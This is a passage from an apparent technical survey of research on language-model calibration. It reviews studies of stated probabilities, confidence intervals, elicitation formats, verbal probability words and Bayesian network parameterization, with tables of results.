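The researchers removed eight problems that someone had already solved, three that had no clear true-or-false form, and two that the model had settled only through a loophole in the wording. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. Its mean stated probability had been 61.7%.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
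| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by saying 50% for every problem. The model's estimates were far too high, but they were still useful for choosing which problems to try first. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714.

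The ranking result is less certain than the finding of overconfidence. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10, so the true value could be anywhere from barely above 0.5 to 0.9. The successes also came in clusters, since one line of argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three.

Adding the probabilities up is more misleading than reading them one by one. The 87 probabilities sum to 53.7, so a user who trusted them would have expected about 54 solutions. If the probabilities had been right and the outcomes independent, the actual total would typically have been within four or five of that sum. It was about 45 lower, because nearly all the errors were in the same direction. Dividing every probability by six would have lowered the expected total to about nine without changing the ranking.

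The gap was probably larger because the model listed only problems that it rated at 50% or more. Estimates picked for being high tend to be too high, as with the ten job candidates earlier. The study therefore can't show how the model would rate problems that a mathematician chose. It also tested only one model in one field.

### Ranges and whole distributions

For an unknown quantity, such as a country's rate of diabetes, a range is often more useful than a single answer with a confidence attached. In the usual test, the model gives 95% intervals, and researchers measure their coverage, the share that contain the true value.

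In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. Only 9% to 44% of the intervals contained the true value, depending on the model and on how long it reasoned. The figure was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, Opus's intervals would need to be about 3.5 times as wide to reach 95%, and Haiku's about 16 times.

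The intervals were too narrow and often in the wrong place. On percentages from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Several models also declined to answer or asked for clarification on a fifth or more of the questions, and the researchers left those responses out. If the models tended to decline the questions they knew least about, the coverage figures overstate their calibration.

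Asking a model for a higher level of certainty may not make its intervals contain the answer more often. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used questions that call for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Across several models, 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the requested level made almost no difference: coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

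Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model works from only part of the distribution that its knowledge supports. If it treats a randomly placed slice holding a share β of the total probability as the whole distribution, an interval meant to cover 99% covers 0.99β. With β at 0.65, coverage would be 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, which is close to the results. But a model that gave the same range at every requested level would produce much the same pattern, so the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

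The researchers also built intervals from the token probabilities GPT-4o mini gave to each possible power of ten. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%, so the token probabilities reflected more of the model's uncertainty than the intervals it wrote.

Newer models were still overconfident in *CausalDS* (2026), which tests AI agents on data analysis, including estimates of how much a treatment changes an outcome. Every model's 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 46%, although each run included at most 34 of these estimation tasks.

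Even random errors in interval width lower coverage, because it can exceed a 95% target by only 5 points but can fall short by 95. If a model's intervals were half the correct width on half the questions and twice the correct width on the rest, its coverage would be about 84%, assuming the errors in its estimates are normally distributed. Width errors of that size can't explain coverage of 9% to 46%.

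A model could reach 95% coverage even if its ranges were poor, by giving an extremely wide range on nineteen questions and a far too narrow one on the twentieth. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas therefore asked for a whole distribution and scored how closely it fitted the truth. The model chose a type of curve, such as a bell curve, and set its two parameters. These parameters determine the probability of every range, so the probabilities are automatically coherent.

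Their 178 questions are about averages and shares in data on jobs, company finance and health. One is about the average weight of American adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. The researchers combined such criteria at random, so probably no one has published the answers for a model to memorize.

They scored each distribution with the continuous ranked probability score:

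CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

Here F(x) is the model's probability that the value is at most x, y is the true value, and the bracketed term is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the squared difference is the Brier score for the claim that the value is at most x. The integral adds up these scores over all thresholds, and a lower total is better.

Renda and colleagues compared the models' scores with that of a simple statistical estimate from five randomly chosen records, such as five patients. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best of the six models tested, scored 1.01 times as high as that estimate on finance, 1.17 times on health and 2.42 times on jobs, so it was at best about as accurate as an estimate from five records. But when the researchers updated o4-mini's distribution with five records, the result was closer to the truth than the five records alone on about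 70% of the questions.

On finance, even the best models needed about three standard deviations either side of their estimate to capture 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated bell curve needs 1.3. On jobs, the distributions tended to be too wide. A model's uncertainty about a statistic predicted the size of its error fairly well on health, but not reliably on finance or jobs. All the models tended to guess too high, whereas those tested by Hobor and colleagues guessed too low on health percentages. Widening every interval would improve coverage in both studies, but it would not correct these tendencies to guess too high or too low.

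### From answers to events

Nearly all these tests use questions about settled facts or the model's own ability, so good results may not carry over to events that haven't happened yet. A model can learn to state its typical accuracy for each type of question, as Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to do. That accuracy might be high for cell biology and low for long multiplication, but it doesn't help the model estimate whether a ceasefire will last until March.

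The conjecture study comes closer, because nobody knew the outcomes when the model gave its probabilities. But those probabilities were about what this model would achieve, so the study is right to count a problem as a failure even if someone else solved it. People outside the study solved three of the 78 problems that the model failed to solve.

LifeEval is the closest of these tests to forecasting an event, since even a perfect forecaster couldn't know when a particular person will die. The best models came within a few percentage points of the correct probabilities on average. But life tables give the frequency of death at every age, and few events that people want forecast have a table like that.

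## The same question in different wordings and answer formats

The tests described so far each asked for a probability in one way. If a model had a stable estimate of its chance of being right, it would give about the same number however it was asked. Researchers check this by keeping the questions fixed and changing only how they ask for the probability.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured confidence in three formats, using five small open models and 500 questions from each of six groups of trivia and mathematics problems. The models stated a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering raises the expected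 score only when p − 2(1 − p) is positive, or p is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. The models stated 90 or more in 87% of cases, but they passed in 27% of those cases.

The formats also ranked the questions differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the numbers correlated at 0.13 with the labels and at −0.07 with the decisions to answer. The labels and the decisions correlated at 0.25. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum correlation they would accept as evidence that the formats measured the same thing. Part of the shortfall comes from the clustering of numbers above 90, which leaves little order to compare. The experiment also tested only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

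### Changing the scale

The way a request is made also affects larger models' answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence on scales with different end points. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. On a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but the models chose one of them at least 58% of the time. Between 9% and 21% of their answers were clearly outside the permitted range.

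When the prompt asked for confidence on a scale from 60 to 100 and defined 60 as no confidence, the models still tended to answer near the top. Dai and Wang used a score that is 1 when stated confidence carries all the available information about which answers are right. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on the usual scale and 0.69 on this one. Every model scored slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one, including GPT-5.2 at 0.95. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the score splits answers at a fixed cutoff, such as 90% of the way up the range. An answer of 95 is above that cutoff on the usual scale but below it on the scale from 60 to 100, where 95 is only 87.5% of the way up.

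Rewording a prompt doesn't always change confidence estimates much. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models. Most of these methods gave similar estimates when the prompt's wording changed but its meaning and the model's answer did not. But they also did poorly at distinguishing answers with different meanings, so estimates that stay stable across wordings aren't necessarily informative.

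### Who gave the answer

The text a chat model receives has markers showing which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the user's part or the model's part and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They tested six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using each of the four options in turn as the proposed answer.

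One study measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to the token "true" when judging the answer, a percentage it wrote, and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which were converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. All three measures were higher when the answer was presented as the model's own.

| Measure | Average rise, six open models | Smallest to largest rise | Rise for GPT-5.2 |
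|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 16 points | 7 to 31 | 8 points |
| Written percentage | 18 points | 2 to 35 | 11 points |
| Seven phrases | 27 points | 3 to 46 | 22 points |

The researchers suggest that a model treats having written an answer as a sign that it was sure of it. In ordinary use that would be reasonable, since a model's chosen answer is right more often than an option picked at random. But here the model had not chosen the answers presented as its own, and three of the four were wrong. The effect may therefore differ in size for answers that a model really gave. On three other sets of questions, two of them without answer options, the average rise was between 8 and 20 points. Besides authorship, the prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

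Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend pasting a model's answer into the user's part of the conversation before asking the model for its confidence. This reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. The confidence values for the four options should sum to 100%. Depending on the measure, they summed to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The method would worsen the calibration of a model that is already underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in ConfidenceBench.

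### Words and numbers

Models often write "likely" or "unlikely" instead of a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven such expressions and compared their answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models' averages followed the same order as people's, and "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" came out close to 0, 50 and 100.

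Models and people differed most on "possible", which models put at 51 on average and people at 37. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. The models put most other words higher than people did too. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 96, compared with 85 for people, so the models placed these two words about 5 points higher on average. The difference between models and people was about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the statistical evidence for those extra 2 points is weak.

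A reader could therefore underestimate a risk, for example if a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance of a side effect and the patient takes it to mean 20%. This assumes that a model maps numbers to words the same way it maps words to numbers. Petridis and colleagues tested that by asking each model for a word to match a given number, then asking separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is the average error from answering 50 every time.

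Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, examined more closely how models turn numbers into words. They gave nine models 100 simulated predictions of an event's probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Their calibration score differs from calibration as defined earlier. It measures whether stronger phrases go with higher values and whether the model uses the full range of phrases.

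GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. Like the other models, it used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the 100 predictions were bunched or scattered. Its score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the predictions. Stating the summary figures in the prompt didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words.

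The two studies suggest opposite biases. The mapping Petridis and colleagues found would lead models to choose words that are too weak for human readers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that the models' words tended to overstate the likelihood when judged by expert definitions, although GPT-5.4's average error was only one point. Most of the models they tested were small, which may explain the difference, but readers still have no single correction to apply.

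### Questions that state the chances

When two formats give different confidence values for the same answer, comparing the values alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Questions about drawing marbles from a bag make it possible to check, because the text determines the correct probability. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) used a prompt in which someone had reached blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and read the token probabilities for the colour of the marble. The correct probability of red is 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

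Twelve models were tested on 165,000 variants of the question with different colours, numbers and orders. None of the models came as close to the correct probabilities as a fixed rule that gave 70% to the more numerous colour and 30% to the other.

A model might give red a high token probability because red is the more likely colour and so the best single guess, even though the researchers had told the chat models to match the numbers. But this doesn't explain why the colours' names and order mattered. When purple came first, GPT-4o mini favoured it for all 100 pairs of numbers, including the half in which white was more numerous. When white came first, the model tended to favour whichever colour was more numerous.

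Lovering and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did better when one of the two numbers was much more common in public text than the other. This may be mostly due to the sizes of the numbers rather than how often the model had seen them. Small numbers are usually more common than large ones, so when the frequencies differ greatly, one kind of marble often far outnumbers the other. Assigning almost all the probability to the more numerous kind is then nearly correct.

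At least two newer models also seem to concentrate on one outcome. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat produced "heads" for every coin flip and "4" for every roll of a die. The test had only a few samples per prompt, and it recorded which outcome the models wrote rather than asking them for the probability.

### Yes/no questions, multiple choice and ratings

The second kind of test is easy with decision models, because they return probabilities directly. For *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026), Porcedda built Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 365 questions that express 92 problems in different ways. Each question gives enough information to work out the exact probability of a proposition. A typical question describes an object drawn at random from 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs", so the probability that it is a zor is 0.8.

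Jev answered each question as a yes/no question, as a choice between "True" and "False", and as a rating on ten levels from "completely false" to "completely true". Porcedda converted the ratings to an average between 0 and 1. Jev's probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 8 points for yes/no questions, 11 for ratings and 24 for True/False choices. Jev gave "True" too much probability in the True/False format.

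Porcedda's proposed reason is that Jev has a third value, "uncertain", which the choice format leaves out. Let T be the share for "true", taken from the rating, and U the hidden share for "uncertain". Dropping U and rescaling the other two shares to sum to 1 gives

P(True) = T / (1 − U), with U = T^0.53 × (1 − T)^1.01.

The exponents come from fitting the curve to Jev's answers. If T is 0.40, U is 0.37, which leaves 0.23 for "false". Without U, the probability of "True" becomes 0.40/0.63 = 0.63, so an event that is more likely false than true looks likely.

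Porcedda measured agreement as 1 minus the distance from the correct probability. For raw choices, the median was 0.771. Running the formula backwards, which turns 0.63 into 0.40, raised it to 0.903. Porcedda also reports 0.978 for a range from T to T + U (0.40 to 0.77 in this example), which counts as fully correct if it contains the correct probability. The ranges were 0.29 wide on average. Extending every raw choice by 0.146 in both directions would have raised the median to 0.917, so much of the gain comes from the more lenient test.

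The gain to 0.903 is real, but it doesn't establish that Jev has a hidden "don't know". The formula in effect converts a choice into the rating that Jev would have given, and ratings were more accurate to begin with. Any curve of a similar shape would work about as well, whatever produces it inside the model. Porcedda likewise presents the hidden share as a description of Jev's answers, not as proof of how Jev works. Mean agreement was 0.880 for corrected choices, 0.886 for ratings and 0.918 for yes/no questions, so a user who can ask a yes/no question gets better agreement by asking one than by correcting a choice.

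In November 2026, Zhou, Yao and colleagues extended the comparison to 13 systems in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*. Some of their questions are about a bag of coloured tokens, much like Lovering's marbles, and others are about a record of when 100 customers first became angry in a chat. The table gives the average distance from the correct probability, in percentage points, for five of the systems.

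| System | Bags, yes/no | Bags, multiple choice | Chats, yes/no | Chats, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-6-luna | 0.1 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 15.4 |
| Jev 1.13 | 3.4 | 21.0 | 3.3 | 19.5 |
| Jev 1.14 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Liquid's d1 | 13.6 | 22.4 | 39.9 | 26.2 |
| Perplexity's pplx-decider-v1.2 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 16.2 | 3.6 |

Jev's weakness in multiple choice almost disappeared from one version to the next, so a correction fitted to the old version could make the new one worse. The better format also varies between models. Perplexity's model did better with multiple choice than with yes/no questions, and the better format for d1 depended on the task.

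These errors change decisions. Zhou and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the model's probability and the correct one fell on different sides of a cutoff, using five cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9. With gpt-6-luna, 0.1% of decisions were wrong for yes/no questions and 16.5% for multiple choice. A rule that gave every option the same probability, whatever the text, was wrong on 13.9% of decisions. Three of the 13 systems did worse than this rule in both formats.

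The researchers call these failures silent because each answer looks valid by itself. Multiple-choice probabilities sum to 1 whether or not they are accurate. Asking about each option separately makes the fault easier to detect. For each of the four colours, gpt-6-luna chose between the drawn token being that colour and being "a colour other than" it. The sum of the four probabilities differed from 1 by 1.76 on average, so each must have been off by at least 44 percentage points on average. Its yes/no answers gave sums of almost exactly 1. In *TypedBench*, by contrast, turning a yes/no question into a two-option choice hardly changed the probabilities of any model tested, so the problem is not general.

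A format that does well on bags of tokens may do worse on less exact questions. Zhou and colleagues asked the systems to predict how 100 people had labelled the relation between two sentences. On this task, gpt-6-luna's yes/no answers were off by 31 points on average, and its multiple-choice answers by 26.

### Which shifts shrink with repetition

Repeating a question removes only the part of the error that varies from one run to the next. If a format leans away from the correct probability by b, and single answers scatter around that lean with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent answers has an expected squared error of

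b² + σ²/n.

If b is 20 points and σ is 3, the typical error is 20.2 points for one answer and 20.0 for the average of a hundred.

The differences between formats are mostly systematic biases of this kind. Porcedda averaged ten runs of each question, and the choice format was still off by 24 points. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their questions after about 11 days, the answers of eight systems changed by between 0.2 and 2.7 points on average. Jev 1.13's answers changed by 0.9 points, while its errors on the bags differed by nearly 18 points between formats.

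The preference for round numbers is systematic too. When the randomness of GPT-5.2's sampling was raised to the standard setting of 1, 88% of its confidence values were still multiples of five. In the test that used words, GPT-5.4 described certainty poorly and chose the same phrases in all ten repetitions of every prompt, so combining the repeated answers could not improve them.

Asking a question in several wordings and averaging the answers can remove errors that remain when the same wording is repeated. Porcedda found that, even after averaging over runs, Jev's yes/no answers differed by an average of 4 points between equivalent versions of a problem, such as a table and a sentence, and its answers in the choice format differed by 10. Each version has its own bias, and averaging over several versions cancels the part that differs between them. Asking with the options in both orders can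 likewise cancel a bias towards the first option. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that every version shares, such as the choice format's bias towards "True".

Changes in the model itself are harder to average out. In its first run, Liquid's d1-ultra was more accurate with yes/no questions about the bags than with multiple-choice ones. About 11 days later, under the same model name, one of two runs showed no clear difference and the other showed higher accuracy with multiple choice. A hundred repetitions on the first day might have given a precise estimate of a difference that no longer held by the later runs.

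## Experiments that ask for several probabilities about one question

Most of the tests so far asked for one probability per question. A prompt can instead ask for several possible answers, each with its own probability. The model then has more probabilities to get right, but this could also help, because writing down a rival answer may show that the preferred answer is less certain than it seemed. Psychologists have similarly asked people to consider the opposite of what they believe in order to correct biased judgments.

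Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the probabilities stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with half the ECE. They also asked for several guesses at once, with mixed results. According to Jhang's summary of the GPT-4 results in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), asking for four guesses instead of one gave a lower ECE on science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions, but a higher one on trivia.

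### Guesses that must sum to 1

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared three elicitation formats in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. In all three, the model reasoned before answering.

- **One answer.** The model gives its answer and its confidence in it.
- **Two guesses.** The model gives two answers with a probability for each. Nothing stops the two from adding up to 110%.
- **Distribution.** The model gives a probability to every possible answer, and the prompt says that these must sum to 1. On questions without answer options, the model lists a few candidates and adds "none of the above" to cover everything else.

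The distribution format had the best average calibration for all four main models. On multiple-choice questions, their ECEs ranged from 0.24 to 0.43 with one answer and from 0.14 to 0.20 with a distribution; on open questions, the ranges were 0.28 to 0.63 and 0.09 to 0.33. The share of correct answers barely changed. The AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.11 in every comparison, so the format did more than lower every confidence by the same amount.

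The improvement depended on how hard the questions were. The table gives the ECE of the two largest models on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Model | Correct | One answer | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA: medical exams | GPT-4.1 | 94% | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| MedQA: medical exams | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.096 |
| MMLU-Pro: exams in many subjects | GPT-4.1 | 81% | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
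| MMLU-Pro: exams in many subjects | DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| MedXpertQA: harder medical questions | GPT-4.1 | 42% | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 |
| MedXpertQA: harder medical questions | DeepSeek-V3 | 31% | 0.573 | 0.467 | 0.275 |

On MedQA, the easiest set, the distribution format made both models' calibration worse. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the questions right in this format, so its ECE would have been 0.060 if it had stated 100% every time. Its actual ECE was 0.073, so it was underconfident on at least some questions. The format seems to lower confidence on easy and hard questions alike, which improves calibration when a model is overconfident and worsens it when the model's confidence was already about right. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, was overconfident even on MedQA, and its ECE there fell from 0.224 to 0.044.

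Asking for several probabilities also worsened calibration on mathematics and physics olympiad problems. Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.239 with one answer to 0.281 with two guesses and 0.305 with a distribution. It also solved fewer of the problems, 67% instead of 73%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model working through a derivation reaches one result and has no natural second candidate, whereas a question such as the title of a singer's first album has several plausible answers. Training the model on the task lowered the distribution format's ECE to 0.205.

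### Rival answers or the fixed total

Asking for a distribution makes the model evaluate rival answers and also requires its probabilities to sum to 1. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues asked for a probability for every option without requiring them to sum to 1. They then had a program divide each probability by the total. The table shows the averages over the three multiple-choice sets.

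| Format | Qwen3-4B: ECE | Qwen3-4B: AUROC | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.425 | 0.658 | 0.263 | 0.648 |
| Two guesses | 0.393 | 0.655 | 0.178 | 0.734 |
| Every option, any total | 0.391 | 0.629 | 0.223 | 0.680 |
| Every option, rescaled by a program | 0.145 | 0.645 | 0.109 | 0.750 |
| Every option, model makes them sum to 1 | 0.202 | 0.670 | 0.136 | 0.760 |

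For Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from making the probabilities add up to 100%. Considering rival answers without that constraint reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.03. If a model gives its favourite answer 90% and two rivals 40% and 20%, the sum is 150%, and rescaling cuts the favourite to 60%. This moves an overconfident model's estimate in the right direction, whether or not the model has reasoned more about the question.

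GPT-4.1 did benefit from giving an alternative answer. Asking it for two guesses, with probabilities that did not have to add up to a fixed total, cut its ECE by a third and raised its AUROC from 0.648 to 0.734. A weak model may be unable to identify which alternative is plausible.

The program's rescaling gave a lower ECE than the model's own balancing, but also a slightly lower AUROC. The ECE advantage came from the hardest questions, where dividing by a large sum happened to bring confidence closer to the low accuracy. On open questions, rescaling lowered AUROC more, from 0.681 to 0.636 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.718 to 0.674 for GPT-4.1. The models' own balancing therefore seems useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, even if the program brings average confidence closer to accuracy.

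Wang and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told models to consider alternative approaches and list their uncertainties, to check whether the distribution format had an advantage simply because its instructions gave more guidance. The longer prompt didn't improve the results.

Nearly all these figures concern only the probability of the option the model ranked highest. The other probabilities may be much worse. For Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues also computed a Brier score over the whole distribution, which adds up the squared errors for all the options and runs from 0 to 2. It was 0.39 on MedQA, 0.45 on MMLU-Pro and 1.19 on MedXpertQA. Giving each of n options the same probability scores 1 − 1/n, which is always below 1. On MedXpertQA, which has the hardest questions, the model's full distributions were therefore worse than equal probabilities would have been, although the format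 had improved the calibration of its top answer.

### The same numbers in one reply or several

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) scored every probability and found that asking for a whole distribution at once usually gave worse estimates than asking for its parts separately.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. If an arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer, smoking is a "parent" of lung cancer. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. If smoking is its only parent, lung cancer's table has two rows, one for smokers and one for non-smokers. The smokers' row might give 20% for cancer and 80% for no cancer. Adding asbestos exposure as a second parent would bring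 the table to four rows, and five yes/no parents would require 32.

The researchers took 80 published networks from fields such as medicine, engineering and finance. They gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 each network's diagram and a description of its variables, and asked them to fill in the probability tables in two ways. In the joint format, the model returned a whole row in one reply, such as (0.20, 0.80). In the separate format, the researchers made one call for each possible value. For example, they asked in one call how likely a smoker is to get lung cancer and in another how likely a smoker is not to get it. They then normalized the separate answers by dividing each by their sum, so that the row totalled 1.

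To compare a row q from the model with the published row p, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is zero if the rows match and grows the more they differ. If the published row is (0.20, 0.80), a model that answers (0.10, 0.90) scores 0.06, and one that answers (0.50, 0.50) scores 0.28. The measure penalizes zeros heavily. An answer of (0, 1) would score infinity, so the researchers replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, which lowers the score to about 4.6. To score a whole network, they added up the rows' divergences, weighting each row by how often its combination of parent values occurs.

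The separate format had a lower median divergence than the joint one in all of the eight models except DeepSeek-V3, and its results varied less between networks. All five models that don't reason at length before answering did better than a row of equal probabilities in both formats. When Nafar and colleagues gave every row the same weight instead, the separate format still did better than the joint one, which did worse than equal probabilities in most models. Token probabilities did worse than random numbers.

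This result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, who compared stating one probability with stating several. Nafar and colleagues compared stating several probabilities in one reply with stating them in separate replies, and in both formats the probabilities covered every option and ended up summing to 1. A model could therefore do best when it gives a probability for every option, each in a separate call. Neither study tested this on the other's questions.

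Nafar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the joint format might perform worse. Early numbers in a reply may bias later ones, and a request for a whole row may be too complicated. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking for the same row with its values in reverse order would directly test the first.

Normalization may be a third reason. For a yes/no variable, the two separate answers are two estimates of the same quantity, and normalizing combines them, whereas the joint format has no second answer to correct the first. For example, if a model overstates the probability of whichever outcome it is asked about by a fifth, 0.20 becomes 0.24 and 0.80 becomes 0.96, and dividing by their sum of 1.20 restores the original values. Combining the answers can also cancel random errors, but this probably mattered little, because taking up to five samples of each question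 made no meaningful difference to the results.

Most variables in the networks have two or three possible values and few have many, so we can't learn from them what happens as the number of values grows. The models' estimates were better than equal probabilities for variables with two or three values, and also for those with four or five in every network except one about industrial dust explosions. They were also better for variables with up to five parents. More parents mean more rows and more complicated questions, but not more numbers in each row.

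The published tables are also an imperfect standard. Some come from data, but others come from experts' opinions or were made up for demonstration, so a low divergence from the tables does not always mean agreement with real frequencies. The networks are public, so the models may have seen some in training.

### Adding a few observations

Nafar and colleagues also used the models' answers as a starting point that real data could correct. They treated each answer as if it came from a small number of imaginary cases, α, and added the real cases to these:

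pᵢ = (αqᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + Σ cⱼ).

Here qᵢ is the model's probability for value i and cᵢ is the number of real cases with that value. Suppose the model gives smokers a 10% chance of cancer, α is 1, and one of four smokers in the data has cancer. The rate in the data is 25%, and the combined estimate is (0.1 + 1) / (1 + 4) = 22%. With no smokers in the data, the estimate stays at 10%.

The researchers drew random cases from each published network. Combining GPT-4o's probabilities with three cases gave estimates closer to the published tables than either 30 cases alone or GPT-4o's probabilities alone. Estimates that started from equal probabilities instead of GPT-4o's were further from the tables. Adding GPT-4o's probabilities still helped with 1,000 cases, because some combinations of parent values are so rare that even a sample of that size seldom includes them. With 10,000 cases, the data alone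 gave closer estimates.

The combined tables also made better predictions on nine real datasets, as measured by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. With ten training examples, adding GPT-4o's probabilities raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 for one kind of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for another. With all the training data, the gains were smaller and may be due to chance. So a few observations can make up for some of the errors in a long table of stated probabilities.

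### Five estimates of one probability

Researchers can also prompt a model for several estimates of the same probability. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang compared a single estimate with five, each with a weight for how likely the model rated it. The weights had to sum to 1, and the final answer was the weighted average.

Each test item had a photo caption, a statement that might be true of the scene, and two extra sentences written by people, one to make the statement more likely and one to make it less likely. The models gave a probability for the statement without either extra sentence and then, in separate calls, with each one. Jhang recorded how often answers were extreme, meaning at most 5% or at least 95%, and how far the extra sentences moved the answers, on average, in the intended direction. The study covered 15 combinations of model and settings, with 120 or 240 items each. The table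 shows four of these combinations.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Average shift, one estimate | Average shift, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 18% | 22.0 points | 22.5 points |

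Extreme answers became less common in all 15 cases, by 7 to 39 percentage points. The response to new evidence weakened in every case except Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

These results don't measure calibration, because nobody knows the correct probability for any item; the writers said only which way each sentence should move the estimate. If a statement is true 97% of the time, changing an answer from 97% to 85% makes it less extreme and less accurate. A model that answered 50% to everything would give no extreme answers, but it would also ignore the evidence. The two small models moved some way towards this, while gpt-6.1-sol gave many fewer extreme answers but kept most of its response to the evidence.

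The weights seem to have caused much of the drop in average shift. In a smaller test on 30 items, Jhang averaged five estimates without weights. GPT-4o mini's average shift was 21.6 points with one estimate, 13.2 with five weighted estimates and 18.7 with five unweighted ones. GPT-4.1 mini's shifts were similar, at 20.5, 12.0 and 18.3. But the standard deviation of the five estimates also fell without weights, from 15 to 7 points in one model and from 22 to 8 in the other, so the unweighted format came closer to asking for the same number five times.

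The shift also depends on how the estimates are combined. In 14 of the 15 cases, it was largest when Jhang kept only the highest-weighted of the five estimates, smaller with their weighted average and smallest with their plain average. For Gemma 4 31B, these methods changed the shift by +0.6, −2.9 and −7.0 points compared with a single estimate. Its less likely estimates were apparently meant to count less than the others, and its weights reflected this.

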